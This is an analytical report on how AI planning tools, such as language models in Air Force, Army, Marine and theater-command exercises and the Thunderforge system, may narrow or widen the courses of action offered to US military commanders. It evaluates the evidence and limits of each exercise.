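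People also filter the options before they reach a commander. Ohlund points out that an air battle manager has no authority to order a space or cyber operation and must "package the options for the general". He wants computers to consider every possible combination so that the right commander receives the best "menu of decisions". A general would therefore see the options that remained after the software had ranked them and a battle manager had packaged them.

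### The Air Force's case for more options

Ohlund's argument for generating many courses of action starts with a bomber that can approach its target from several directions. Each route has its own dangers and needs different support, such as refueling aircraft, surveillance or attacks on air defenses. A staff that works out only one route may never learn that another would put fewer crews at risk. Before DASH-3, he said he hoped machine-written courses of action would "help illuminate risk", along with the opportunities and equipment each choice might gain or lose (Henley, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, 2025).

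He also values the plans that nobody carries out, because they give commanders alternatives as the battle changes. Software can explore many courses of action, even though commanders execute only a few. If three plans all rely on the same refueling aircraft, for example, losing it rules out all three. A larger set is more likely to include a plan that doesn't need that aircraft.

Staff Sergeant Jacob Mucheberger, a participant in DASH-2, told DefenseScoop that when he needs to investigate something, he automatically thinks of the RC-135, a reconnaissance aircraft. A space-based sensor might do the job without endangering the aircraft, and a longer list of options could make that safer choice easier to find. Colonel Jonathan Zall, who developed the Air Force's decision model, similarly hopes that a "rich set of options" will offset human biases.

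This is a strong case for using software to widen the choice of means. But Mucheberger's example is about how to investigate something and Ohlund's is about how to bomb it, so neither addresses whether to attack. More options can help with that decision too, but only if the software is allowed to propose something other than an attack and the proposal ranks high enough to be shown.

### The 2026 rounds

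During MASH, which ran for two weeks in May 2026, members of the Space Force worked alongside Air Force battle managers. Captain Adam Sochia, one of the battle managers, said his team could now complete five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour that one had taken a week earlier. In DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026), Ohlund said that the early trends matched previous rounds but that analysis was still under way, and he gave no viability rate.

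Another DASH followed in July. The software teams had to recommend actions against targets and generate courses of action quickly, according to a photo caption in the U.S. Air Force's *DAF Accelerates Joint C2 with AI, Space Force Integration* (2026). Henley, in *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration* (2026), reports that the organizers build real-time changes in the rules of engagement, which govern when the military may use force, into their scenarios. If the rules tighten halfway through a problem, the top-ranked strike may become forbidden, and the software has to offer another option. Ohlund said the experiment also focused on game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, and that participants faced ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. The September release on this round gives no option counts or viability rates.

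## Exercises in which US planning staffs worked with a language model

The Air Force sprints gave people and software the same small problems and compared the answers. Army and Marine officers have also used language models in longer staff exercises, where a team can consult the model, dispute its answers or ignore it for hours. Accounts of these exercises suggest that a model can affect the set of options at several points, including some where it doesn't write courses of action.

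Nobody in these exercises randomly assigned officers to plan with or without a model, and only the Army's Command and General Staff College reported results for teams that worked without one. Participants wrote most of the accounts, and some had built the tool they were judging. Most of the accounts that name a model refer to an old one, either GPT-4o, from May 2024, or an equivalent of GPT-4.1, from April 2025. Even Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* calls the early efforts "small and disconnected", though the company sells these tools and wants the military to test more of them.

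### The Army War College's flawed first plan

The US Army War College educates senior officers and runs wargames for Army headquarters. In 2025 it tried Donovan, a Scale AI product that gives officers a language model on classified networks.

The college found serious faults in the tool early on. *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter* (Wilcox and Pfaff, 2025) describes a week-long secret-level game that May. Donovan could not calculate, so when an officer asked how long a movement would take, its answer was a guess. It could not reason reliably about maps, and it lost track of earlier exchanges unless users managed its memory. The faults remained because the program that paid for the licenses could not pay for further development.

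A planner needs those skills to judge whether a plan is feasible. On July 18, a team of officers on a course for theater army staffs, which run the Army's forces across a whole region, used Donovan, running GPT-4o, in a game set in the Pacific. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) reports that the organizers at first discouraged the team from using the tool because of what earlier games had shown. As soon as the organizers allowed it, still early in the game, the team asked Donovan for solutions. Donovan's first plan looked valid but did not account for limits on resources.

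Thirty minutes into the game, the players realized the plan was flawed. One of them still deferred to the tool, saying, "The machine said it was okay." The team was slow to adjust and nearly lost.

Wilcox and Metcalf, who both teach at the college, blame anchoring and automation bias. The player's remark supports this explanation, because the player still treated the tool's approval as an argument after the team had found the flaw. But people also stick with bad plans they wrote themselves, and the article includes no results for a team that planned the same phase without the tool. It also omits the number of courses of action the exercise team wrote. The exercise is therefore some evidence that a model's draft can delay fixing a bad plan, but it doesn't show that the draft left the commander with fewer options.

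The team probably made things worse by asking for a plan before it had much work of its own to compare with the answer. Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners think a problem through before they consult a model. This seems right, because a staff that has already worked out how many ships it has will notice sooner when a plan needs twice as many.

### An aggressive recommendation and no mention of Taiwan

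On July 1, new Army strategists used Donovan in a national security crisis exercise. They had to develop US policy positions after a Chinese cyberattack. This was a strategic problem, so the students could consider diplomacy, sanctions, force or doing very little.

The policy the students proposed was far less aggressive than the model's first recommendation. Wilcox and Metcalf report this in one sentence without describing either proposal, so the model might have recommended anything from a retaliatory cyberattack to air strikes. They don't quote the prompt either, and the model may have recommended aggressive action because a student asked for a "strong response". This is a single, unmeasured case of a model putting an escalatory option first, though it is stronger evidence than a violent plan for seizing a bridge.

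The students may have resisted the model's influence, but anchoring can pull people toward a proposal even when they reject it. Suppose the model's recommendation rated 8 on a ten-point scale of aggressiveness and the students' policy rated 4. The recommendation had no effect if a class without the model would also have settled on 4, but it moved the students two points toward escalation if that class would have settled on 2. Only a second class without the model could have shown which of these happened.

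The students could see that the recommendation was aggressive, but they had no similar cue that Taiwan was missing from the exercise. The scenario, the students' papers and the model's output all left it out. At the end, the lead facilitator remarked that student proposals had stopped addressing Taiwan ever since it "stopped being a popular topic in the news".

Overlooking an issue means missing a whole group of options. For example, a US government thinking about Taiwan might escalate by moving ships toward the island, or show restraint by privately assuring Beijing that the US response to the cyberattack would not change Taiwan's status. Neither option is likely to make the list if nobody connects the cyberattack with Taiwan.

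Wilcox and Metcalf argue more broadly that command decisions need "abductive" logic, which they define as deciding in the face of the unknown, without any precedent. In their view, language models cannot do this, however they are prompted, because their design only lets them predict from earlier examples.

Taiwan is an odd example of something unprecedented, because it is among the most discussed disputes between the United States and China. GPT-4o's training data must have contained a great deal about it, so a model that relied on familiar patterns should, if anything, have been more likely to bring it up. A simpler explanation is that the model answered the question it was asked using the scenario it was given. The article does not report whether anyone asked it what the papers had left out.

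The students missed Taiwan too, although they are supposed to have the kind of reasoning that the model lacks. If the facilitator was right about the news, they were also relying on whatever they had seen most recently. The exercise shows that a model may fail to correct a team's blind spot, which is a good reason not to rely on one for that, but it is weak evidence about what models can never do.

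In May 2025, before the exercise, Wilcox and his colleague William Barry had already made the same claim about abductive logic, in nearly the same words, in Modern War Institute's *Neocentaur*. This may explain why the college's faculty saw the missing Taiwan issue as a failure of logic, though it does not make the claim wrong. Wilcox and Metcalf acknowledge that their evidence is "anecdotal and experiential".

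### A year of exercises at the Marine Corps college

The Marine Corps Command and Staff College ran five planning exercises in its 2024–25 academic year and gave a small number of students a language model tool in four of them. Chapa and Cantu, one a faculty member and the other a graduate, drew their findings from student surveys and the vendor's records of how often people used the tool, but they published no usage figures.

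Students used the tool mostly in mission analysis and less in later steps. Chapa and Cantu think models help most with divergent thinking, which is easiest to see in mission analysis. Their account also suggests other reasons for the decline. Many students had little practice, and their enthusiasm turned to frustration when they could not get useful products. Teams also tended to settle questions by talking to one another. Students who kept using the tool in later steps rated its answers more highly, but they may have been the ones who were best at using it or liked it most.

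Expertise also affected how useful planners found the model. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to consult it when the exercise made him a logistics or information planner than when he worked on artillery. In the final exercise, the staffs were large enough for many students to work in their own fields, and those who consulted the model often found nothing new in its answers.

This is a sensible way to use a general-purpose model, but the officer who most needs the tool's help with logistics is also least able to tell when its answer about logistics is wrong. If the tool wrongly lists a road as unusable for fuel trucks, an experienced logistician may object, while an artillery officer may write it down as a fact. Every plan that needs the road then looks infeasible. The college did not measure whether anything like this happened.

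Chapa and Cantu want planning teams to reorganize around the tool. Leaders would write prompt templates in advance, and teams would have to consult the model at fixed points, such as mission analysis, risk assessment and the comparison of courses of action. Officers would compare their own analysis with the model's, so they would usually think first, which might have helped the team at the War College. The templates would need care, because if leaders write one to request routes, targets and timings, every team that uses it will get only those, without a suggestion to negotiate.

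### Mission analysis at the Command and General Staff College

The most detailed trials took place at the Army's Command and General Staff College at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, which mainly teaches majors. In one, fourteen students analyzed a mission in the usual way while two others used AI agents. These agents were language models with standing instructions and a set of documents for a particular job. Thad Weist, an instructor, and Skyler Kepley, a student, describe the trial in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

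The agents ran on a model equivalent to GPT-4.1 and divided the work between them:

- The first read the order, the doctrine and the commander's guidance, and listed tasks, facts, assumptions, limits and risks.
- The second described the terrain and the enemy.
- The third combined these lists into a problem statement, a mission statement and proposed criteria for evaluating courses of action.
- The fourth turned the results into a briefing without seeing the original documents.

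The fourteen students took about five hours, and the pair took two, including an hour to set up the agents. In total, the students spent roughly 70 person-hours and the pair spent four. Weist and Kepley found the agents' problem and mission statements clearer than the students' versions, but the agents could not draw maps. They rated the agents' briefing 60% equivalent to the students' briefing, or 90% when they excluded slides that depended on graphics.

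"Equivalent" is a strange measure of quality because a score of 100% meant an exact match with the students' briefing. The agents would lose points for noticing a limit that fourteen people had missed. The article doesn't say who did the scoring or whether they knew which briefing the agents had produced.

The third agent's work matters most for the option set because it proposes the criteria on which the staff ranks its plans. In the bridge example, changing the weights was enough to change which plan ranked first. If an agent proposes speed, surprise and simplicity, a plan to surround the enemy and wait is set to rank badly before anyone writes it. The same plan would rank better if the agent proposed casualties and the risk of a wider war. Weist and Kepley do not list the criteria their agent proposed.

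The agents' briefing also had no risk assessment, which Weist and Kepley attribute to gaps in the instructions. This omission could affect the acceptability test, but it is easy to notice because every officer expects a slide on risk. A missing assumption or limit is harder to notice because no expected slide is missing. The fourth agent could not have restored one because it saw only what the others had written.

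Weist and Kepley accept the objection that a fluent, orderly analysis can hide trade-offs that a human staff would have brought out by arguing. They answer that officers must check the output, and that the time saved lets them think harder about how to frame the problem. Both could be true, but the trial ended with the briefing, and nobody wrote courses of action from the two analyses to see whether they differed.

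### When the model judges the wargame

Weist, Kepley and a third officer, Braxton Musgrove, had earlier used a similar model to umpire a staff wargame, which they describe in *Accelerating Decision-Making*, published in Small Wars Journal. The staff brought two courses of action of its own, so the model could not add an option, though it could still make one of the two look better than it was.

For the first course of action, the staff gave the model a long prompt that listed every friendly action in detail. The results consistently favored friendly forces, and officers had to keep correcting them. For the second, the staff ran two copies of the model in parallel, one with the detailed prompt and one with a short prompt that gave only the main effort and key tasks. The officers judged the short prompt's results far more realistic.

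A staff that uses a model to compare plans could give its favorite an advantage unrelated to merit by describing it in detail and the alternative in two lines. A restrained plan might well get the shorter description, because there is less to say about units that hold their positions. The evidence comes from one wargame and the officers' own sense of realism, but the effect would be easy to check by giving the model the same plan at two lengths.

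Officers' sense of realism can also be wrong. In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to pin down more than five enemy companies. The model judged that the battalion would keep 75% of its strength and reduce the enemy to 40%, which struck the staff as too optimistic. When they asked for its reasoning, it cited the air and artillery support that was fully available. The officers had assumed, without saying so, that this support would have only a marginal effect. They reran the turn with different assumptions:

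| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly strength left |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

This showed that the model responded to its inputs in a sensible order. Weist and colleagues say it proved the model's logic sound, but all four percentages could still be too high. More interestingly, the disagreement exposed an assumption the staff didn't know it had made. If the officers had simply overruled the model, they might have rejected a workable plan.

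A larger wargame followed on November 12, 2025. Two groups of sixteen students spent three days developing courses of action for a war in the Indo-Pacific, then tested them with a model that had the scenario, doctrine and tables of missile effects. *AI-Enabled Wargaming at the U.S. Army Command and General Staff College* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), written by instructors and students who took part, reports that the groups completed nine turns in under three hours, while teams without AI completed no more than two. The nine appears to be a total for both groups, so the advantage per team may have been smaller. More turns give a staff more chances to test alternatives it would otherwise drop for lack of time.

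In the sixth turn, the model identified a critical fuel shortage at a staging base that the logistics planners had not yet noticed. The students also had to correct the model repeatedly because it underestimated enemy missile salvos and produced optimistic loss estimates, much like the umpire with the detailed prompt. An umpire that favors friendly forces makes attacking look safer, which could lower a cautious plan's ranking or remove it from the list.

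The account also reports that the AI-assisted teams found 40% more risks and branches, but gives no counts. *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration* (Hauck, 2026) adds that instructors and five students built the tool in a little over a week and that everyone received two hours of training. Regina Ebell, one of the student builders, said she learned to refine her questions instead of accepting the first answer.

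### Choosing the enemy's likeliest plan

A model can also influence options through its assessment of the enemy. Another student group at Fort Leavenworth had no intelligence officer for an exercise, so it used Claude, Anthropic's model, to help judge which of five courses of action the enemy was following. The students wrote instructions for standard intelligence products, loaded the scenario documents and entered 40 reports word for word as they arrived (Noll and McConnell, *Designing AI Integration*, 2026).

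Claude gave a 60–65% probability to an enveloping attack at Lop Buri and 30–35% to an attack through Tak Fa. It put the other three plans, including one in which the enemy dug in and defended, below 5%. The students gave more weight than Claude did to the heavy bridging equipment, which suggested an attack through Tak Fa. They kept Claude's assessment as a contrary view and watched whether later reports supported it.

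The choice affects the friendly plans. If a staff expects the attack at Lop Buri, it will put its reserve there, and its three courses of action may differ only in how they use that reserve. It has more reason to consider waiting if it thinks the enemy is digging in. The low figure for a defensive enemy looks reasonable here, because the reports described an aggressive advance. Claude's summary also advised both friendly divisions to prepare for the main attack, which kept the second possibility open. Noll and McConnell do not report which plan the exercise's designers had chosen for the enemy, so readers cannot tell whether Claude or the students judged the bridging equipment better.

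Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a capstone exercise at the college in which a language model acted as a virtual higher headquarters, a convenient way to give students someone to report to. Because a higher headquarters sets a staff's task and limits, a model in that role could have more influence over which options the staff considers than a model that drafts plans for the staff.

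### What the later exercises do to the War College's claim

The claim that models cannot reason about unprecedented situations dates from 2025, and its supporters had observed GPT-4o. Several later results count against the broader idea that a model can't show planners something they have missed. One model identified a fuel shortage, and another led a staff to notice its hidden assumption about air and artillery support. Working out an enemy's plan from 40 reports also reasonably fits the usual philosophical definition of abduction as inference to the best explanation.

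None of these results tests the narrower claim, because motorized armies have always faced fuel shortages, the umpire used doctrinal tables, and Claude chose from a list of five enemy plans. A proper test would give current models and human staffs a situation that neither had seen before and compare what they noticed. Until someone does that, the claim that models lack this ability by design is a conjecture, and the Taiwan episode barely supports it.

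In the November wargame, the builders worked around each of the practical weaknesses people had complained about in Donovan by hand. They supplied probability tables to help with the mathematics and a lettered grid to help with the map, and they re-entered the background when the conversation grew too long for the model. The weaknesses remained, but they no longer prevented useful work.

In the War Room podcast *Human Agency in the Age of Autonomous Systems* (2026), War College faculty members Wilcox and Metcalf again argued that AI can help with the "science of control" but cannot master the "art of command". A reply to a listener on the same page mentions an officer from an allied country who had a team of AI agents plan alongside a human team. The outputs were "broadly similar", though they emphasized different aspects and varied greatly in detail. This similarity makes it harder to argue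 that models are unsuited to planning, but it doesn't refute the point about command, which is partly about who should bear responsibility for violence.

### The brigade that kept the model out of course of action development

The 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models in most of its planning during a training exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, in April 2026, but had people write the courses of action. This was the most realistic of these exercises because the brigade faced a live opposing force and its soldiers were waiting for the orders.

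The brigade's commander and his staff explain the rule differently. In the transcript published by Wright (2026), in *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation*, Colonel Ryan Bell repeats his technical reason, that the models handle three-dimensional space poorly. Three of his staff officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, say that the step depends on tactical imagination and the commander's sense of acceptable risk. If a model became good at reading terrain, Bell's reason for the rule would disappear, but the officers' reason would largely remain.

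The plans officer, the commander and the operations officer stood at a map and built the concepts by hand. The officers write that the AI was "in the room" but "was not the author." No model had offered them a finished plan, so they could not anchor on one the way the War College team apparently did.

The time savings seem to have been large. The staff produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each. Bell said the defensive order was ready 72 hours ahead of time, whereas brigades at Fort Polk normally publish theirs about when the enemy's scouts set out. He also said the staff averaged a little over four hours on wargaming and could test several branches of a plan. However, no similar brigade went through the same exercise without AI. This brigade also had more than 500 drones and a new organization, so it is unclear how much of its success came from language models.

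Before anyone drafted a course of action, one tool searched the division's order for tasks and limits, and another drafted the mission analysis, which the operations officer took into the briefing as a working product. The intelligence section's chatbot processed more than 25,000 reports from drone sensors in ten days. Once they had a plan, the officers used models to help challenge it. The brigade's executive officer had one generate pointed questions, such as what would happen to the fire support plan if the main attack broke through thirty minutes early.

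That last use seems especially promising for widening the options, because a question can reveal a gap without offering a ready-made plan to fill it. If someone at the War College had asked Donovan for questions about the students' policy, one might have been about Taiwan.

### How a model can shape options without writing any

The earlier uses are harder to square with the idea that people alone decided the options. Consider the battalion that has to seize a bridge by six in the morning. Suppose a model drafts the mission analysis and the officers then write every course of action themselves. A single line in the draft could still change their list:

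| Line in the draft analysis | Likely effect on the list |
|---|---|
| The march upstream takes an hour longer than it really does | Plan B, the boat crossing, misses the deadline and fails as infeasible |
| "Implied task: secure the main road to the bridge" | Plan A, the attack down the road, starts with an advantage |
| No mention that the brigade wants the bridge's defenders alive for questioning | Nobody has a reason to draft plan D, the siege |

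The brigade's officers caught time and distance calculations that were off by thirty to sixty minutes, wrong unit names, reversed phase lines (the lines on a map that mark stages of an advance) and control measures that were not in the original order. The officers do not say whether any of these errors appeared before the courses of action were written down.

The second resembles the implied task in the mission analysis example from Park and colleagues' South Korean design, which is to secure a route so that the unit can seize its objective. The higher headquarters' order states the specified tasks, so a model only has to find them. Implied tasks require judgment about how the unit will do the job, so a model that lists them has begun to choose a plan. Park and colleagues warn that staffs should not base mission analysis on the written order alone and must keep updating the analysis with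 information from the battlefield.

The third line is an omission, the kind of error the brigade's safeguards may be weakest against. Every error on the officers' list is a false statement that someone could find by comparing the draft with the order or the map. Yet in the MA-Bench tests of newer models, about six in ten failed requirements were points the models had left out. Either the brigade's tools omitted little or the staff did not notice the omissions, and the list of caught errors doesn't show which. An officer has to reread the whole order to find an omission, which is the work the tool was meant to save.

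Drafts may also change the tone of what they summarize. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four small or old models summarize news interviews and product reviews, and found that the sentiment changed in about 22% of cases. In the interviews, the most common changes were from negative to neutral and from neutral to negative. Either could mislead a staff, by making a warning sound less urgent or a routine enemy movement sound like a threat. In *Frame In, Frame Out*, Pastorino and Moosavi (2025) compared 27 models and found that their news summaries often contained more framing, meaning selective emphasis, than summaries by people. Neither study used military texts, and Alessa and colleagues assumed that a change in framing affects readers without measuring their decisions.

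Whether officers stick to a draft is less certain. In *Neocentaur*, Barry and Wilcox quote an Army division's operations officer who said that short-handed staffs find it easier "to edit than create". Barry and Wilcox worry that a tired staff will accept most of what a tool gives it. *The Dynamic Organization of Sustained Human-AI Cognition* (2026) reviews one experiment in which people who saw AI images while designing had fewer and less varied ideas, but it also notes that AI suggestions can free people from a fixed idea. A mission analysis may anchor officers less than a finished picture or plan does, because it is a list of facts and limits, or it may anchor them more, because they treat an approved list of limits as settled.

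The officers at Fort Polk could reasonably answer that they validated the essential tasks, assumptions and risks themselves, and that their commander knew the division's order and gave his own guidance. Human staffs also misread orders, especially when tired, and their mistakes shape the options in the same way. If a model misses fewer limits than a tired captain does, using it for mission analysis could give the commander a better set of options.

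That is possible, and the brigade's rule is still worth having because it keeps a polished machine-made plan from being the first one the commander sees. But the rule governs who writes the courses of action, and a model can influence them earlier. There is fairly strong evidence that models leave things out of mission analysis, but the evidence that staffs keep a flawed draft is mostly anecdotal. None of these exercises traced whether a flawed draft leads to a narrower set of options, which is inferred from how the planning process works.

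A staff college could test in an afternoon whether an omission in a model's draft analysis changes the courses of action that staffs write. Instructors would give several student staffs the same order and a model's draft analysis, with one limit or assumption removed from half of the drafts. They would then count how many staffs in each half wrote a course of action that depended on that limit or assumption.

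## Planning software at US theatre commands

A theater command is the headquarters responsible for US forces across a whole region. It writes plans for wars that may really happen, and its options can go to the Secretary of Defense and the President. Since 2025, two theater commands have been testing Thunderforge, a planning system that uses language models. Most public information about it comes from the Pentagon office that ordered it and the company that sells it.

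### The Thunderforge contract

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, announced the Thunderforge contract on March 5, 2025. It chose Scale AI, the maker of Donovan, to lead the work. According to Scale AI's *Introducing Thunderforge* (2025), Microsoft supplies language models and the defense company Anduril connects Scale AI's own model to its simulation software. Defense One's *Pentagon to build AI for war planning in Europe and Asia* reports that the Pentagon did not disclose the contract's value. The first two users were Indo-Pacific Command and European Command.

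DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands to get new generative AI tech for operational planning, wargaming* reports that the military wanted software to write draft plans and orders, run automated wargames of courses of action, and compare their advantages, disadvantages and risks. Futurism's *AI Agent of Warfare* quotes a Defense Innovation Unit statement that planners would use the software to "generate multiple courses of action". The same system could therefore drop an option during drafting, testing or comparison.

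Indo-Pacific Command was already using a language model by May 2025, when Bob Stephenson, its director of requirements and resources, said the model helped with "courses-of-action assessment". Defense One's *INDOPACOM brings AI to wargaming exercise* (2025) reports that the command was about to add Thunderforge to Pacific Sentry, an annual exercise against a simulated enemy. The command also tried some of Thunderforge's features in a tabletop exercise that June, according to an IEEE Spectrum report excerpted in beSpacific's *Thunderforge Brings AI Agents to Wargames*. By January 2026, Scale AI described testing as "underway" at both commands.

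### How the agents draft, simulate and revise

Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes a three-layer system. Planners type requests in ordinary language, agents turn them into simulator runs, and existing military simulators calculate what happens. One of the first simulators is SAFE-SiM, from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, which models missions from the seafloor to space and runs faster than real time.

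The agents then repeatedly collect the results of a run, write a report that planners can question, and start further runs with changed variables. Scale AI expects this to produce thousands or even hundreds of thousands of variations. Planners see a "structured set" of them and pick the best for the commander.

Faster simulation could strengthen the case for restrained options. Today a simulation needs specialists and can take days, so modeling is often the first thing staffs drop in a crisis. A staff that could run a simulation in an hour might test a plan to wait instead of rejecting it on instinct. The agents should also point out weaknesses in a plan that human planners missed.

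However, like the South Korean designers, the company promises too much when it writes that such systems "deliver every option". If the agents run 100,000 variations and show planners only ten, that is one in every 10,000.

Bryce Goodman, who leads the project for the Defense Innovation Unit, warns that a language model might write a convincing plan that sends a warship through Australia. A simulator with a map should catch that mistake, but it only tests the plans it receives, so it can't detect that an option is missing.

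### How a simulated wargame could drop a restrained option

Thunderforge could drop restrained options, though nobody has reported that it does. Suppose a hostile navy blockades an ally's port, and a staff has to plan how to reopen it within 30 days. The staff starts with three options: strike the blockading ships, escort merchant ships past them, or keep the fleet at a distance and negotiate.

1. An agent translates each option into ships, positions and routes. An offer to negotiate has none of these, so the third option becomes a fleet that stays where it is.
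2. The simulator plays the enemy. If the blockading ships have fixed orders, they stay until someone drives them off, and negotiation can't succeed.
3. The software scores the options by the chance that the port reopens.
4. Agents rerun the best options with small changes. After 200 more runs there are strikes at night, strikes by submarine and strikes from long range, but still only one version of the negotiation.
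5. The planners see the ten highest scores, and all ten are strikes or escorts.

With invented numbers, the first scores might look like this:

| Option | Chance the port reopens in 30 days | US ships lost |
|---|---|---|
| Strike the blockading ships | 80% | 4 |
| Escort merchant ships | 60% | 1 |
| Keep the fleet away and negotiate | 0% | 0 |

The scores leave out the chance that a strike starts a larger war and the chance that the other government accepts a deal. If a deal had a 50% chance, negotiation would score close to the escort, and no ships would be lost.

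A simulation doesn't have to favor force, though. If the staff ranked the same options by ships lost, negotiation would come first. The direction of the bias depends on what the software measures. Scale AI's description of SAFE-SiM mentions mission effectiveness, logistics and force structure, but no political measure. The company also imagines in the paper an agent that "examines political and economic shifts", but doesn't say whether its findings would affect a plan's score.

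Adding a political score is also hard because nobody can test a government's resolve the way engineers can compare a simulated missile with test flights. An invented number could mislead a commander more than having no number at all. It would probably be better to keep at least one restrained option on the list whatever its score, mark its political result as unknown, and let the commander judge it.

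### The 36% figure

Scale AI's *Test More Courses of Action (COAs) and Plan 36% Faster*, a sponsored page on Defense One's website, advertises that the company's agents cut planning time by 36%. The page promotes an eBook about Thunderforge and similar tools. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary, makes a narrower claim. In a test by an unnamed defense research organization, planning teams finished mission analysis 36% faster, and their work was at least as good as that of control groups.

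Mission analysis is one of the seven planning steps. If it takes five hours of a twenty-hour planning effort, a 36% cut saves 1.8 hours, or 9% of the total. The test used control groups, so it is still better evidence than most of the staff exercises, but neither page gives the number of teams or their task. The figure also doesn't measure the courses of action that came afterward.

In an undated memo, Scale AI concedes that senior leaders lack "credible proof" of which tools improve planning speed or the quality of courses of action. The company wants every major wargame involving AI to compare staffs that use it with staffs that don't, which would be a good way to get that proof.

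### Faster options at the nuclear and transport commands

In June 2026, two commanders described how AI was speeding up their planning: General Randall Reed of Transportation Command, which moves US troops and equipment around the world, and Admiral Richard Correll of Strategic Command, which manages the nuclear arsenal. Most of the examples in DefenseScoop's *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI* (2026) concern routes, supplies and equipment management, although the headline refers to war plans. Reed said his staff could give Correll transport options sooner, so that Correll could develop his own faster. Neither commander gave figures.

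Transport options help determine which larger plans are feasible. If software finds a way to have refueling aircraft in place in two days instead of ten, a strike becomes possible eight days earlier, perhaps before diplomats have had time to negotiate. But a president who knows that forces can arrive quickly can also wait longer before sending them.

Correll said that Strategic Command would keep a human in the loop for decisions about nuclear forces. This important safeguard covers who makes the decision, but software could still help write or rank the options that person sees.

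Transportation Command's use of such tools grew during the Iran war. *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators* (Vincent, 2026) reports that technical specialists built prototypes of dozens of apps beside the people who would use them. According to DefenseScoop's *AI to help make logistics less predictable and vulnerable to adversaries* (2026), Reed has warned that enemies could manipulate algorithms and push logisticians into "catastrophic decisions based on hallucinated intelligence". For example, a false report that a port is damaged could make every plan that uses the port look infeasible.

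### Target options are different from courses of action

Another kind of tool suggests targets. In June, Tucker (2026) described one in *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* and noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

A target option is something a force could hit, while a course of action sets out what the force will do, in what order and for what purpose. In the battalion's attack on the bridge, the target options might be the defenders' mortars, radio post and supply trucks. Any of them could form part of plan A, the attack down the road, but none is a plan for taking the bridge. A commander choosing among targets has usually already decided to strike, so the lack of an option to negotiate is little evidence of bias.

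A commander with time to think can show restraint by hitting an empty runway instead of a barracks, or by leaving a target alone. Stephenson said in March 2026 that Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, was carrying out about 1,000 "fires" a day, or about one every 86 seconds. In Defense One's *INDOPACOM was all in on Anthropic. Now it’s working to adjust* (2026), he also lists what a staff must check before a ship launches a missile, including its fuel, the launcher and how it will reload. An agent can help with all of these checks without assessing whether the strike is a good idea.

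The Pentagon's Agent Network project covers both planning and targeting. The Defense Department website AI.mil describes its range as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", where the kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. If planning agents can draw on a long list of ready targets, strike plans may become easier to complete than other plans. This is a guess, and no published result supports or refutes it.

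### NATO's Maven Smart System

NATO uses the Maven Smart System, a platform that brings military data together for headquarters staffs. The strategy scholar M.L.R. Smith writes in *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026) that NATO announced in August 2026 that the system was fully operational. About 550 people used it in exercises at NATO's Joint Warfare Centre in Norway. The announcement is evidence that Maven is widely used, but Smith's account does not establish that it writes courses of action for NATO commanders.

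NATO has tested language models in wargames. The NATO Joint Warfare Centre's *From Strategy to Code* (2025) describes the centre's first such experiment, held on November 28, 2025. The experiment used AI in every part of a wargame at once to find out whether people and models could work together.

Smith argues that AI can affect which alternatives a staff generates and how it evaluates them. The Institute for National Strategic Studies' *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* goes further, asserting that AI systems increasingly determine how options reach US commanders. Both arguments are plausible, but neither author compares lists of options produced with and without the software.

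### Several framings at US Forces Japan

Christopher Denzel, a Marine planner at US Forces Japan, gives the most useful account of a language model in a working headquarters. He says he and his colleagues mainly used Claude Sonnet, an Anthropic model, for live planning, through Maven on classified networks. They also experimented with Ask Sage, which offers models from several companies.

The planners asked the models to define the purpose of the US Forces Japan headquarters, a question that comes before any course of action. The headquarters prepares forces for war, manages an alliance and handles policy and diplomacy, often at the same time. *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It’s Not* (Denzel, 2026) reports that every framing the models wrote was orderly and defensible, but each failed at a different point, usually by placing one role above the others. For example,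 a framing built around readiness for war might treat diplomacy as a supporting task, and a staff working from it would have less reason to write diplomatic options.

Because new framings took little effort to produce, the planners could compare several and look for where each failed. They then advised the commander to accept three roles with separate missions and functions rather than pick a single framing. A staff that had asked for only one framing and polished it might never have noticed the conflict.

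Denzel wants staffs to show commanders several framings, with an analysis of where each one fails. This is more useful than asking a model for ten similar plans, because commanders learn what they give up with each choice. He also warns that models write balanced plans so easily that a staff can brief one before anyone has decided what matters most.

He also argues that no algorithm can decide what deserves priority. A model will rank objectives if asked, so it is doubtful that algorithms lack the ability, but he has a stronger case that they lack the authority, because a commander has to answer for the ranking. His article gives one planner's personal view and includes neither the text of the framings nor a comparison with a staff that worked unaided.

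The model he used was also due for replacement. President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's tools in early 2026. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that the Defense Department was preparing to take all its classified AI work off the company's models by October. Stephenson said Indo-Pacific Command was hurrying to become "model-neutral", meaning able to switch models. Switching could change which options appear, since models may differ in how readily they escalate in simulated crises.

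### What the commands have not published

The commands have not published the prompts their planners use. Asking a model for "options to defeat the blockade" can produce different answers from asking for "options to respond to the blockade". The commands have not published their document libraries either, so outsiders can't tell whether a model is given diplomatic plans as well as war plans.

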